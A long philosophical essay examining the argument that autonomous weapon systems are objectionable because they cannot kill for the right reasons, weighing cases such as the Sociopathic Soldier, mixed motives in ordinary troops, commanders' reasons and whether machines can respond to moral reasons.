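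Madock is wrong that the Sociopathic Soldier kills indiscriminately and without any reason. A soldier who killed indiscriminately would break the rule of distinction, and we could object to him on that ground without mentioning his motives. The Sociopathic Soldier does have reasons for killing, such as an officer's order, but no moral ones.

The description of the soldier covers distinction and proportionality but leaves out necessity, which may affect how readers react. If he met a lone sentry whom he could easily capture, he could shoot the man without breaking either rule, and he would have no reason of his own not to. Readers who imagine him doing this are objecting to unnecessary killing, which is a fault of conduct. To test whether motives matter in themselves, we should add that he takes prisoners whenever a good soldier would.

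### From wrong reasons to no reasons

The argument that Purves and his colleagues draw from the two cases has roughly five steps.

1. Whoever decides that a particular person should die ought to decide for the right reasons, that is, because of the considerations that make the killing right.
2. If an army knows that a fighter will make such decisions without the right reasons, it has a strong pro tanto reason not to use that fighter, however well he keeps the rules.
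3. A strongly autonomous weapon system decides that particular people should die.
4. Such a system cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all.
5. So an army has a strong pro tanto reason not to use strongly autonomous weapon systems, even if they decide as well as soldiers do.

The third step is meant to separate weapons from driverless cars, which seldom have to decide who dies. The fourth depends on what it takes to act for a reason, which philosophers dispute. We can grant both for now. On this view, a machine would act for no reason even if engineers wrote down all of morality correctly and the machine followed it perfectly, so the argument does not rely on the claim that morality is uncodifiable. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on the paper, the appeal to right reasons is mainly a reply to critics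 who point out that a machine without moral judgement might still hit fewer of the wrong people.

The case of the Racist Soldier makes it plausible that nobody should kill out of hatred, but a machine hates nobody, so it would satisfy that rule automatically. Purves and his colleagues need a more demanding rule, that every decision to kill should be made for a good reason. The Racist Soldier breaks both rules, so our dislike of him does not tell us whether the demanding one is correct. The Sociopathic Soldier breaks only the demanding rule, so if we object to him, it must be because he lacks something that a machine also lacks. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on his case.

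The Sociopathic Soldier acts for non-moral reasons, while the machine, on the authors' view, acts for none. Some of our unease about him may be horror at a damaged person, and if so we cannot carry it over to a machine. People ought to care about each other, so a man who feels nothing when he kills lacks something that a human being should have, but we do not think that about a landmine. The difference between the soldier and the machine may therefore matter, even though someone who thinks a love of orders is an inadequate motive for killing will hardly be reassured that the machine has no motive at all.

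The sociopathic soldier is probably not to blame. Researchers disagree about whether psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, or recognise moral facts but are unmoved by them. Purves and colleagues suppose for their example that he cannot appreciate moral reasons, and it is hard to blame a man for ignoring reasons he cannot appreciate. If anyone in the example has done wrong, it is more likely whoever sent him. This fits their argument, because nobody can sensibly blame a weapon either, and their conclusion is about the decision to use it.

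The sociopathic soldier also makes us uneasy because we suspect that a real sociopath would stop obeying the rules once his officers stopped watching. We are supposed to ignore this suspicion in the example, but that is difficult. So suppose that a colonel has to choose between two riflemen for one post. Both would fire the same shots at the same people, take the same prisoners, and obey every rule until the war ended. One regards each death as a bad thing that he had sufficient reason to bring about, while to the other it means no more than stamping a form. It seems reasonable for the colonel to choose the first. This is some evidence that there is a reason to prefer soldiers who act for the right reasons, but it is not much evidence that this reason is strong, because any small advantage can break a tie.

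The authors compare the Sociopathic Soldier with a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller called Jim arrives in a town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other one himself. Utilitarians say that he should. Williams thought that this was probably right, but he complained that utilitarians made the answer look obvious. Killing is similarly easy for the Sociopathic Soldier, even when it is right. The comparison seems apt, but it supports a modest conclusion, because Williams thought that a person who did the right thing without difficulty would have missed something important about it, not that Jim must refuse.

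### Tolerating a few sociopaths and recruiting them

Real armies contain some sociopaths, because recruiters find them hard to screen out, and few people think this makes it wrong to have an army. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing that a small number will get in differs importantly from adopting a national policy of deploying large numbers of them. They regret the small number, but most people will accept it as unavoidable, and nothing makes deploying AWS unavoidable in that sense.

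The reply is right about how people would react, but it is less clear why they would. Suppose that one army of 100,000 contains 500 sociopaths whom its recruiters failed to notice, while another army of the same size forms a special corps of 500 sociopaths and sends it to the front. If these men all kill equally often, both armies carry out the same number of killings without the right reasons, and anyone who objected only to those killings would have to object to both armies equally. I assume most of us would object more to the corps, because the government picked those men for the work and could have avoided this without losing anything by not forming it. The other army could only have kept its sociopaths out with better screening, which costs money and turns away some suitable recruits.

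An army that buys autonomous weapons chooses them for the work, but more people may die if it goes without them. The difference between tolerating sociopaths and recruiting them therefore strengthens the objection to these weapons less when they have a large advantage over soldiers than when they have none.

The authors also imagine a state that sends racists to fight as official policy, and suggest the Confederacy in the American Civil War as a model. Such a state endorses its soldiers' hatred, so we can no longer dismiss it as a private failing. The authors think this should worry even people who regard motives as a private matter, since using AWS may become official policy too. But a government can use machines without endorsing their lack of reasons, just as a hospital can buy a ventilator without endorsing its lack of concern for the patient. The government may just want fewer people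 to die. The racist policy was so bad because the state itself had contempt for the people it attacked, and a policy of using AWS doesn't have to involve contempt.

### Right intention, from rulers to riflemen

The demand for right reasons has a long history. In the fifth century Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, wrote to the general Boniface that he should kill enemies in battle out of necessity, not because he wanted to. Elsewhere he wrote that the real evils of war were cruelty, vengefulness and the lust for power, more than the deaths of people who would have died eventually anyway. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas made right intention one of three conditions for a just war, along with a just cause and the authority of a ruler. He thought a wicked intention could make a war wrong even if it met the other two conditions.

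Modern writers still count right intention among the conditions for a just war, but they usually apply it to the decision to go to war. A military ethics paper from the Simons Center (2026), which traces the tradition from Augustine, places it under *jus ad bellum*. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips 2021) does the same, listing it with just cause, proper authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. On this reading, the condition covers why a government fights but not the reasons for each shot. It would apply directly to an autonomous weapon only if the weapon could start hostilities without human oversight, the possibility Phillips examines.

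Dombrovszki therefore objects that the argument stretches the principle. In his view, traditional just war theory does not require soldiers to act for the right reasons in everything they do on the battlefield; only a special version of the theory does. This is largely correct about the modern theory, but the older sources are more mixed. Augustine was advising Boniface, a soldier in the field, about killing and not about when to declare war. But Augustine also thought that a soldier who obeys an unjust king may be innocent, because obedience is his duty. If a soldier may rely on his orders to that extent, the Sociopathic Soldier, who kills because he has been ordered to, might not be far from what Augustine required.

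A tradition can be wrong or incomplete, so it matters more whether there is a good argument for extending the rule. One objection to extending it is that a soldier kills as an agent of the state, so his private motives are no more relevant than those of a clerk who stamps a passport. Purves and colleagues reply that a police officer's intentions still bear on how we judge what she does in her official duties. Suppose she arrests a burglar, lawfully and on good evidence, because she has a grudge against his family. We think worse of what she did, and a chief who knew about the grudge would have some reason to send another officer. But the burglar can't complain that nobody should have arrested him. The example shows that motives matter in official work, but not that a bad motive makes an otherwise proper official act wrong.

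Another reason is practical. The law of armed conflict does not require right intention, and some writers justify the omission on the ground that people's intentions are hard to discover. This is a sensible reason to leave the requirement out of a law that courts have to apply to human beings. It doesn't apply to machines if, as the authors believe, machines have no intentions to discover.

The case for requiring right reasons also draws on Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972), which argues that even war is a relation between persons. Nagel holds that hostile treatment must be justified by facts about the person who receives it, and that good overall effects are not enough. An army may shoot a machine gunner because he is firing on its men, but it may not shoot his children to make him stop, even if that would end the battle sooner. This naturally suggests that whoever shoots the gunner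 should do so because of what he is doing.

Nagel's principle requires a justification of the right kind, and if a machine fires only at people who are firing at others, there is one in every case. The principle does not quite require that whoever fires have the justification in mind; one would have to add that. Nagel did say that we must treat even an enemy as a subject, and some critics of AWS build on that remark. But their objection is then that the machine fails to respect its target, which is different from objecting that it has no reasons.

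### Whether motives can make a killing wrong

Purves and colleagues borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum to show that reasons change what an agent does. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The acts look alike from outside but do seem to differ in value. Yet we wouldn't normally say that the spiteful person was forbidden to give Mary flowers, so the example supports the claim that reasons affect an act's value, but not that they affect whether it is permissible.

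The same gap appears when the authors restate their objection in terms of moral worth, saying that autonomous weapons are morally problematic because they cannot perform morally worthy actions. Julia Markovits, in a 2010 paper, holds that an act is morally worthy if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives a child the correct change acts with moral worth if he does it because the money is hers, but not if he does it only because a policeman is watching. Markovits's account takes an act that is already right and asks how much credit the agent deserves for it. The shopkeeper who fears the policeman still gives the correct change. Similarly, a machine might kill exactly the people whom it is right to kill and deserve no credit, and it is not obvious why an army should look for weapons that deserve credit.

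Many philosophers think that motives never, or hardly ever, affect whether an act is permissible. Mill wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. Judith Thomson gave a military example in 1991, in which a pilot ordered to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital asks whether he may. Thomson thought it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on his intention in dropping the bombs. He needs to think about the factory, the children and the war, and examining his own motives would only distract him.

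T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he distinguished between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it to criticise how somebody decided. The Racist Soldier is open to severe criticism, but if he asked whether he might fire at an advancing enemy, the correct answer would be yes, as it would be for any other soldier. Scanlon allowed that motives can matter as evidence of how someone will act, since a guard who hates his prisoners is more likely to beat them. The equality assumption makes such evidence irrelevant, because it already specifies how well the machine will decide.

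This is the main weakness of the right-reasons argument. If Thomson and Scanlon are correct, the first step is true only as an ideal of how fighters should think, and a fighter who doesn't think that way may still act permissibly. Killing by machine would then be regrettable in roughly the way an insincere apology is. The argument has at least three possible defences.

Michael Slote has defended a theory on which an act is right only if it has a virtuous motive. If he is correct, no killing by a machine could ever be right, which is a stronger conclusion than the case against autonomous weapons requires. But the theory also implies that a man who rescues a child for the reward has not acted rightly. That is very hard to believe, so it seems better not to rest the case on this theory.

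A more persuasive defence begins with discrimination. An employer with two equally good applicants for one job may turn either down for no particular reason. But if she turns one down because he is black, she wrongs him. So it seems that the reason for an act can sometimes determine whether it is permissible. Scanlon explains such cases by the meaning the act has for other people, but he does not deny that they are wrong. This supports the demand for right reasons in the case of the Racist Soldier, especially if he deliberately picks targets from the group he hates when he could equally well have fired at others.

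But the example counts against extending the argument to machines. If the employer chooses between the two applicants by tossing a coin, she has no good reason for her choice, yet neither applicant has a complaint. The harm in the example therefore came from the employer's bad reason, not from her lack of a good one. Killing is much more serious than hiring, and it would be monstrous to toss a coin to decide whether to shoot a man, but that is because the result wouldn't depend on whether he was an attacker or a farmer. On the equality assumption, the machine's decision depends on that difference as reliably as the patrol's does.

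I think the best defence gives up the claim that the machine's killings are impermissible and focuses on the choice to deploy it. Thomson's pilot can't settle whether to drop the bombs by consulting his own motives. But the colonel with two riflemen is asking about their motives, which for him are facts about the options, like the men's eyesight. So he can agree with Thomson and Scanlon that each shot would be permissible whoever fired it, and still hold that he has a reason to send the man who understands what he is doing. The paper's claims about both the Racist Soldier and AWS concern deployment, so this version stays close to the original argument.

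The difficulty with this version is explaining why the colonel should care. We usually care about a subordinate's motives because they help predict what he will do, and in this example they predict nothing. The remaining reason is that it is better, other things being equal, for killings to have moral worth than to lack it. Some people find this evident, others find it faintly superstitious, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement. A town choosing between two equally capable lifeguards, one who cared about the swimmers and one who cared only about his wages, might well prefer the first, but it would not keep him if he let one more person drown each summer than the other would. Defenders of this view could answer that taking a life calls for more thought than saving one. That is plausible, but the seriousness of killing is also a stronger reason to want fewer mistakes.

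### What follows on the road into town

In a four-page paper in *Res Publica*, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, James Simpson argues that we have very good reason to think the argument is unsound, meaning that a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow. Simpson and Madock both take the argument to conclude that using the machines is simply impermissible. Its authors claim only that there is a strong pro tanto reason against using them, which could be outweighed if the machines were much better. They say that if nothing outweighs this reason, using the machines could be wrong all things considered.

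How much this qualification matters depends on the case. The patrol on the road into town met 1,000 people and wrongly killed five. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 were attackers, that both the patrol and a machine would have killed all of them, and that every soldier on the patrol fires for the right reasons. Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) criticises this idealisation of soldiers by comparing the machine with real troops.

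If the machine also wrongly kills five, and the soldiers are in no danger, the two options differ only in cost and in the reasons behind the 105 killings. Even a fairly weak moral reason against the machine could then decide the matter, unless the savings were large. So Simpson and Madock describe the conclusion well enough for this case, because a pro tanto reason is decisive when nothing opposes it. But the case is rather artificial, since an army would seldom replace its soldiers if it gained nothing by doing so.

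Now suppose that the machine wrongly kills only two people. Three innocent people are saved, but 102 killings, 100 of them justified, lack the right reasons. Anyone who prefers the patrol must think that having about 34 killings done for the right reasons (102 divided by 3) is worth at least one innocent life. I doubt many people would accept this once they saw it in these terms, though some might. The blog post on Philosophical Disquisitions uses a starker example, in which a soldier of sound judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine does so 5 per cent of the time. If each killed 1,000 people, the soldier would kill 200 wrongly and the machine 50. Anyone who still preferred the soldier would be giving up one innocent life for roughly every seven killings done for the right reasons.

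This calculation assumes that the objection grows with the number of killings. It might instead be an objection to the policy, and weigh the same whether the machine guards the road for a week or for ten years. In that case any lasting advantage would eventually outweigh it, since the machine has spared three lives after 1,000 people and thirty after 10,000. The authors say only that the machines would have to be significantly better, not how many lives they would have to spare to outweigh the objection. Counting by killings seems more natural, because the first step of their argument is about each decision that a particular person should die.

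Suppose that a corps of sociopaths, calmer than ordinary troops, would wrongly kill two of the people on the road where the ordinary patrol would kill five. If the travellers did not know which of them would be killed, nearly all of them would presumably ask for the sociopaths, even if they disliked them. Their preference isn't conclusive, since the 100 attackers will also die and may have a legitimate interest in how they are killed. But it suggests that even in the authors' own example, a fairly small improvement in accuracy can outweigh the objection.

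In the remaining case, the machine and the patrol again make five mistakes each, but the patrol also loses four of its own soldiers to the attackers. Counted the same way, an army that keeps the patrol loses one soldier for about every 26 killings done for the right reasons. Soldiers accept some risk when they enlist, so one might give their deaths less weight than those of the travellers, but in a just war they have done nothing to deserve to die. If the machine made three fewer mistakes and also spared the four soldiers, keeping the patrol would mean losing one life for about every fifteen such killings.

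Riesen's essay on the Blog of the APA goes further and concludes that a state would be obliged to deploy law-abiding autonomous weapons, because they would protect its own people from harm. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk would not create this duty if killing without the right reasons were an injustice to the person killed, but the discussion of motives gives little support for that claim. An attacker whom it is permissible to kill has no obvious complaint about his killer's reasons. If the objection is only that such killings lack moral worth, the army has to weigh it against its soldiers' lives, and four lives count heavily against it.

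But remote control might save those soldiers too. If they could watch the road through cameras and fire from safety, and made the same five mistakes, a person would still decide about each traveller, and the four lives would no longer be a reason to prefer the machine.

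## Ordinary troops with mixed motives, and the commander who gives the order

The example so far assumes that the soldiers guarding the road into town fire only for the right reasons. Real soldiers sometimes fire out of hatred, to avenge a friend, or because everyone else is firing. Garry Young therefore argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* that an army choosing between fighters solely by their reasons for killing should prefer machines to the troops it actually has.

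### Ideal troops, regular troops and machines

Young compares autonomous weapons with ideal and regular troops. Ideal troops always act for the right reasons. Regular troops probably do, though nobody can guarantee it. If Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are correct, an autonomous weapon never acts for the right reasons, but it can never act for the wrong ones either, so Young ranks it above regular troops. He holds that motives alone would justify preferring human soldiers only if the soldiers were ideal.

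This is easy to accept when the troops are bad, and harder when they are fairly good. Suppose that the patrol and the machine kill the same 105 people: the 100 attackers and five travellers mistaken for attackers. The patrol kills 95 of them for the right reasons and ten out of hatred. (A soldier who shoots a traveller he honestly mistakes for an attacker counts as acting for the right reasons.) The machine kills no one for the right reasons and no one out of hatred. Whether the machine is better than the patrol depends on how bad it is to kill out of hatred, compared with how good it is to kill for the right reasons. If one hateful killing cancels out ten done for the right reasons, the machine is slightly better, because the patrol's ten hateful killings would cancel out 100 and it has only 95. With nine hateful killings, the patrol would be better, by 96 to 90.

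If only ideal troops are preferable to the machine, then the machine must be preferable even to a patrol with a single hateful killing. That killing would have to outweigh the patrol's other 104, and for a whole army it might have to outweigh many thousands. No ordinary way of weighing killings against each other gives that result. It follows only if avoiding killings for the wrong reasons takes priority over securing killings for the right ones, almost regardless of the numbers.

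This priority has some merit. Most hospitals would rather lose a cruel nurse than gain a saintly one. If killing for the right reasons merely earns the killer some credit, while killing out of hatred shows contempt for the victim, it makes sense to worry more about the hatred. Still, a hospital with one cruel nurse among 105 should dismiss her, and nobody would propose replacing the other 104 with machines because of her. Young's ranking is more plausible where an army cannot identify the soldiers who hate until they have killed someone.

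Young adds that even the preference for ideal troops is open to challenge, because using machines can save human lives, and ideal soldiers are as easy to kill as any others.

This argument applies equally to regular troops. Where soldiers' lives are at stake, it may settle the matter without any ranking of motives, so the ranking matters most when nobody on the army's side is in danger, as when soldiers fire by remote control from a bunker. If these soldiers and the machine would make the same mistakes, Young's ranking implies that the army has reason to keep ideal soldiers but replace ordinary ones. Operators in a bunker have less cause for fear and revenge than infantrymen do, so they may come closer to the ideal, but the ranking still implies that the army has reason to replace them if they fall short of it.

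### When motives are mixed

The count so far allows only one reason for each killing, but soldiers often have more than one. Suppose that the enemy killed a corporal's friend yesterday. Today a man on the road raises a rifle at the corporal's section, and the corporal shoots him, partly to protect the section and partly in anger. On a strict test, any bad motive means that he did not act for the right reasons. On a lenient test, he did act for the right reasons if he would have shot to protect the section even without the anger.

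The choice of test can reverse the result. Suppose anger or hatred plays some part in 40 of the patrol's 105 killings, but in 32 of those 40 the soldier would have fired anyway. The strict test counts all 40 as killings for the wrong reasons, which leaves 65 for the right ones. The lenient test counts only the other eight as wrong, which leaves 97. If a wrong killing again cancels ten right ones, the machine comes out ahead on the strict test, by 400 to 65, but behind on the lenient one, by 80 to 97.

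The lenient test seems better. A doctor who treats a patient because the patient is ill still acts for that reason even if he also likes the fee. Fear also seems less clearly a wrong reason, since the raised rifle that frightens the corporal also makes it permissible to shoot. If so, regular troops act for the right reasons more often than their emotions in battle would suggest.

Nobody knows the true figures. The Iraq survey linked anger to the mistreatment of civilians, but it does not show why soldiers fired when they were entitled to. Young describes regular troops as likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, which is a sensible assumption but is consistent with almost any of the numbers above.

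### Whether no reason is better than a wrong one

Purves and his colleagues could reply to Young with their rule that whoever decides that a person should die must decide for a good reason. A machine without reasons breaks that rule 105 times, while a patrol that commits ten hateful killings breaks it ten times. Young's ranking therefore holds only if killing for no reason is much less bad than killing for a wrong reason.

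An example in the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) seems to support this claim. A state is tempted to arm one side in a civil war, but its allies may use the weapons to win and then to take revenge for old religious conflicts. MacIntosh suggests that autonomous weapons programmed by the state might be more just, spare more lives and interrupt the cycle of revenge. Many people would probably prefer the machines here. But the militiamen, besides being vengeful, would kill people whom the machines would spare. If both would shoot exactly the same people and stop at the same moment, the preference would be much weaker.

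*Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh 2021) gives another example, which does keep the harm constant. A few people in a room must be stopped to save a larger number elsewhere. Someone could throw in a grenade, which would kill some of them, maim others and lightly injure the rest. Or someone who could move at super speed could go round the room with a sack of shrapnel and push a piece into each person, choosing who dies. The injuries are the same, but MacIntosh thinks it is worse to choose who gets which. If he is right, a killing can be less bad because less deliberation went into it.

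He limits the point to cases where everyone in the room is equally liable to attack, so that any choice among them would be arbitrary. He wants careful individual decisions if one man is a psychopath and another is unlikely ever to hurt anyone. The people on the road into town also differ in ways that matter. A machine that decides as well as the patrol will sort them just as carefully, but the grenade example does not show that careful sorting is enough when it is done without reasons.

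The Sociopathic Soldier, who kills because he loves following orders, is a problem for Young's ranking. If a love of orders is not a wrong reason, then a corps of such men would rank above ordinary soldiers on motives alone, which is hard to believe. If it is a wrong reason, that is presumably because it has nothing to do with what makes the killing right. But the machine does not care about what makes the killing right either, so it seems to have much the same defect. One could correctly reply that caring more about orders than about lives is a vice, and that machines have no vices. That explains why we think badly of the man, but less clearly why an army should prefer the machine.

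The philosopher Linda Eggert offers a way to rank ordinary soldiers above machines without idealising the soldiers. She holds that we owe it to one another, as far as we can, to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. This is why, in her view, we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges. Many people fall short of this standard, but that means only that we should not trust everyone with such decisions either, not that machines qualify.

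On Eggert's view, the important thing is the capacity to care about getting decisions right, which the corporal has even on the day he shoots in anger. In ordinary life this capacity is valuable largely because it restrains people, but under the equality assumption the soldiers' consciences prevent no more wrongful deaths than the machine's software does. The remaining argument is that we owe each other decisions made by beings with this capacity. That may be correct, but it is fair to ask what the man whom the corporal kills in anger gains from the corporal's capacity to do better.

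### Whose reasons matter

If an officer fires a missile at a column of tanks to stop an invasion, we ask about her reasons, not the missile's. If an autonomous weapon is also an instrument, perhaps we should ask only about the reasons of whoever sends it. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) comes close to this view, holding that such weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made. Sparrow, a critic of the weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the strongest form of his own objection, that they fail to respect the enemy's humanity, depends on regarding the robot itself as doing the killing.

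Young considers the possibility that a machine's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. This could support using machines, because a good commander would supply the reasons they lack. It could also count against using them, because a commander who hates the enemy could express that hatred through them. Young rejects the point as a ground for preferring human troops, regular or ideal, to machines.

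MacIntosh wrote in 2016 that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier who is more or less well armed, vulnerable, obedient or morally discerning. In each case the commander deputises an agent whom he does not then directly control. In *Fire and Forget* MacIntosh adds that commanders already leave decisions about life and death to subordinates who have their own detailed criteria, so they cannot really say in advance who will be killed, how or when. He defends this delegation partly because commanders who had to make every such decision themselves would suffer moral fatigue.

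This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a commander must know whom his order will kill, but a weaker one to the right-reasons argument, because the subordinates usually have reasons of their own. MacIntosh himself grants about as much as Purves and his colleagues could ask for. He says in the 2016 article that we should let a device choose its own behaviour only if it can do "the right things for the right reasons" in the settings where we mean to use it.

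By 2021 MacIntosh seems to ask for less. He replaces the popular demand for meaningful human control over weapons with a demand for "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He says we would pick a good robot that would not kill an undeserving person over a bad human who would. A machine that always killed the right people for no reason would meet this standard but fail his earlier one. The two standards may be compatible if we judge the whole chain of command together. MacIntosh also holds that people divide moral labour, so that a private need not master what a general must, and no single agent has to get all of morality right. The commander could then have the reasons while the machine did its limited part, but that would make the machine much more like the missile than the soldier.

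In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard (2017) argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form, with nothing in between. He thinks Purves and his colleagues are incoherent when they describe a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them. His *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) sets out the consequences. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for what it does in proportion to its autonomy, but it may also have rights and interests, and we could seriously wrong it by switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars. If it is not an agent, we should appraise it as we would any set of collective decision procedures. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether those procedures run as software or are carried out by workers in an office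 building.

An autonomous weapon may be like a tax office, which can refuse a refund although no single clerk has considered the whole case. When an office does this, we examine the rules and the people who wrote them. If the comparison holds, the demand to act for the right reasons still applies, but to designers, commanders and ministers, who can meet it.

These may not be the only two possibilities. A guard dog picks which intruder to bite. Nobody made that choice for it, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen it, yet we do not hold the dog morally responsible. The dog does have interests, which shows that something can have some of the features Robillard groups together in a genuine agent without having them all. Purves and his colleagues need the machine to decide only in the thin sense that the dog does. Eggert thinks the comparison with institutions risks underestimating how far a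 machine's choices are its own. She also thinks autonomy is not all or nothing, since the same system may do some things under human control and others by itself.

Eggert also raises the possibility that handing an act over to something without duties might change whether the act is permissible. She uses the well-known case in which you could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, perhaps partly because you would be using him as a means. A robot arguably uses nobody, because it has no intentions. If that part of the wrong disappears, it may be permissible for the robot to push him, and then it is hard to say why you may not put the robot on the bridge.

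In war, commanders could exploit the puzzle. A bomber crew may not attack villagers to terrify the enemy, but it may sometimes destroy a weapons factory while foreseeing that some villagers will die. If the only difference is what the crew intends, an officer might hope to remove it by sending a machine that intends nothing. Eggert suggests avoiding this by looking at the victims' rights instead of the agent's state of mind, for example by programming a weapon never to kill civilians. That seems right for the villagers, but it also makes the right-reasons argument look weaker, because the more the wrongness of a killing depends on the victim's rights, the less it depends on anyone's motive.

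### An order to clear a ridge

Suppose that forty enemy fighters hold a ridge and are shelling the town below. No one else is on the ridge. A colonel orders the ridge cleared and can send either a platoon or a strongly autonomous weapon system. Either would kill the same thirty men and spare the ten who surrender. The platoon's soldiers would kill twenty-four of the men for the right reasons and six out of hatred.

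If the weapon is an instrument, the colonel himself kills the thirty men, using an elaborate munition. He does not know which thirty they will be, but neither does a gunner who shells a ridge. The weapon may work for hours after he launches it, but MacIntosh argues that striking hours or days after the decision to use a weapon differs only in degree from striking seconds after it. If the colonel's reason for launching the weapon is to stop the shelling, which is what justifies the killings, then he kills all thirty for the right reason.

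If the weapon is an agent, the colonel's reason explains why it was on the ridge, but the weapon itself chose each man as a target, and it did so for no reason. We already judge soldiers this way: a rifleman who shoots someone out of hatred still acts hatefully, even if his colonel had a good reason for sending him there.

The results also depend on why the colonel gave the order.

| Who clears the ridge | The colonel wants to stop the shelling | The colonel hates the enemy |
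|---|---|---|
| Machine, as instrument | 30 for the right reason | 30 for a wrong reason |
| Machine, as agent | 30 for no reason | 30 for no reason |
| Platoon | 24 for the right reasons, 6 for wrong ones | 24 for the right reasons, 6 for wrong ones |

A machine that is an instrument does as well under a good colonel as ideal troops would, so there is no need for Young's claim that having no reason is better than having a wrong one. Under a hateful colonel, the same machine does worse than the platoon, and the fact that the weapon itself can never act for a wrong reason does not make up for this. This seems to be a reason to prefer soldiers, though Young denies that commanders' reasons provide one.

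However, the table is unfair to the machine because it counts the colonel's hatred against the machine but not against the platoon, although he gave both the same order for the same reason. If we count the hatred on both sides, it cancels out, and the remaining difference is that the platoon has motives of its own and the machine has none. This supports Young's verdict, though the hatred is still a good reason to replace the colonel. A platoon might refuse a criminal order from him, but on the equality assumption the machine would refuse it too.

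The choice between the two readings may also be less stark than it looks. It seems to depend more on how much the colonel has settled by giving the order. It cannot depend on whether he could foresee which men would die, since he could not have foreseen that with artillery either. On a ridge that holds only enemy fighters, he has already decided that anyone who does not surrender is a target. The machine must recognise surrender, and it chooses whom to attack first and from which side, but it hardly decides who is liable to be killed. The colonel's reason therefore applies to nearly every killing there, and the right-reasons argument gives little ground for objection. MacIntosh uses a region of this kind, with no civilians in it, to argue that a machine may be more precise than a person.

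Suppose six shepherds, some carrying old rifles, have gone back up the ridge for their animals. The colonel ordered the attack because of the shelling, which the shepherds have nothing to do with. The machine has to decide whether a particular man with a rifle is a fighter or a shepherd, and the colonel has not considered that man. If the machine correctly kills a fighter, the colonel's reason applies to him, although it was the machine that identified him as a fighter. If it kills a shepherd, there was a reason to clear the ridge but none to kill him. Whether the colonel is to blame for that death is a separate question. On the road into town, where nine people in ten are not attackers, an order to stop the attackers leaves even more for the machine to decide, and the comparison with a missile is weakest.

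## A machine that could itself act for moral reasons

The right-reasons argument implies that the machine on the ridge acts for no reason when it spares a shepherd. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this is true of any machine, however well it decides. If they are wrong, their objection does not apply to a machine that acts for the right reasons. But another objection may then arise, that nobody is entitled to build a machine for war if it understands why it should not shoot a shepherd.

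### What acting for a reason requires

Madock concedes in a note that machines do, strictly speaking, have reasons for their decisions, though not humanlike ones. He may mean only that something explains what a machine does, just as rusted bolts can explain why a bridge fell without being the bridge's reason for falling. Purves and his colleagues can agree with that and still deny that a machine can take anything to be a reason.

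Purves and his colleagues use two accounts of what acting for a moral reason involves. On T. M. Scanlon's account, someone who takes a fact as a reason has a belief-like attitude that the fact counts for or against an act. A rifleman who holds fire because a man has dropped his weapon accepts that the surrender counts against shooting. On Mark Schroeder's account, someone who acts for a reason finds certain considerations about how to achieve their ends salient, and so finds themselves thinking about these when they think about the act. The dropped weapon comes to the rifleman's mind as he considers firing. Purves and his colleagues hold that a computer can have neither attitude. They reply to those who expect engineers to replicate the human mind that many philosophers accept well-known counterexamples by Ned Block, John Searle and others.

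Robert Sparrow, who also opposed autonomous weapons, assumed in 2007 that such machines would have beliefs, desires and values, at least in a loose sense. He wanted to show that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the machine did, which is easier to show if its choices come from its own states. Purves and his colleagues, by contrast, need a machine that chooses but has no reasons for its choice.

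Whether a machine could act for moral reasons depends largely on whether beliefs and desires have to be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to have them. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that they do not. Somebody can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without feeling anything. The most popular theories explain belief in terms of internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, none of which seems to require feeling. If one of those theories is correct, Scanlon's account does not by itself exclude an unfeeling machine. Schroeder's account sounds more like a description of experience, but "salient" could also mean whatever directs an agent's deliberation.

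Semler thinks that to respond to moral reasons, an agent must be able to notice what matters morally in a situation, treat it as counting for or against an act, and control its decisions accordingly, so that it would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. The machine on the ridge would qualify if it noticed that a man had surrendered, counted this against firing and so held its fire, but would have fired if he had only been reloading. Semler does not claim that any existing system meets this standard.

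On this account, the equality assumption poses a problem for the right-reasons argument. A machine that decides as well as soldiers in a wide range of cases must adjust its decisions to surrender, threat and danger to bystanders in roughly the right way, which is already a large part of responding to reasons. It is not all of it, because the machine might be responding to something that usually accompanies those reasons. For example, a machine that spared everyone with raised hands might make the same decisions as soldiers for months, then fail to spare a man too badly hurt to lift his arms.

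The comparison with the Sociopathic Soldier also weakens. He spares prisoners because he loves following orders, so he would presumably shoot them if ordered to. A machine that refused such an order because the prisoners had surrendered would be responding to a reason he does not care about.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that responding to reasons means feeling their pull. Semler answers that people make many decisions without any such feeling, and that if we learned that someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not call them unresponsive to reasons. This seems right about an ordinary person, but we naturally imagine someone who has felt the pull of reasons on other occasions. It is less clear whether an agent that has never felt it would count as responding to reasons.

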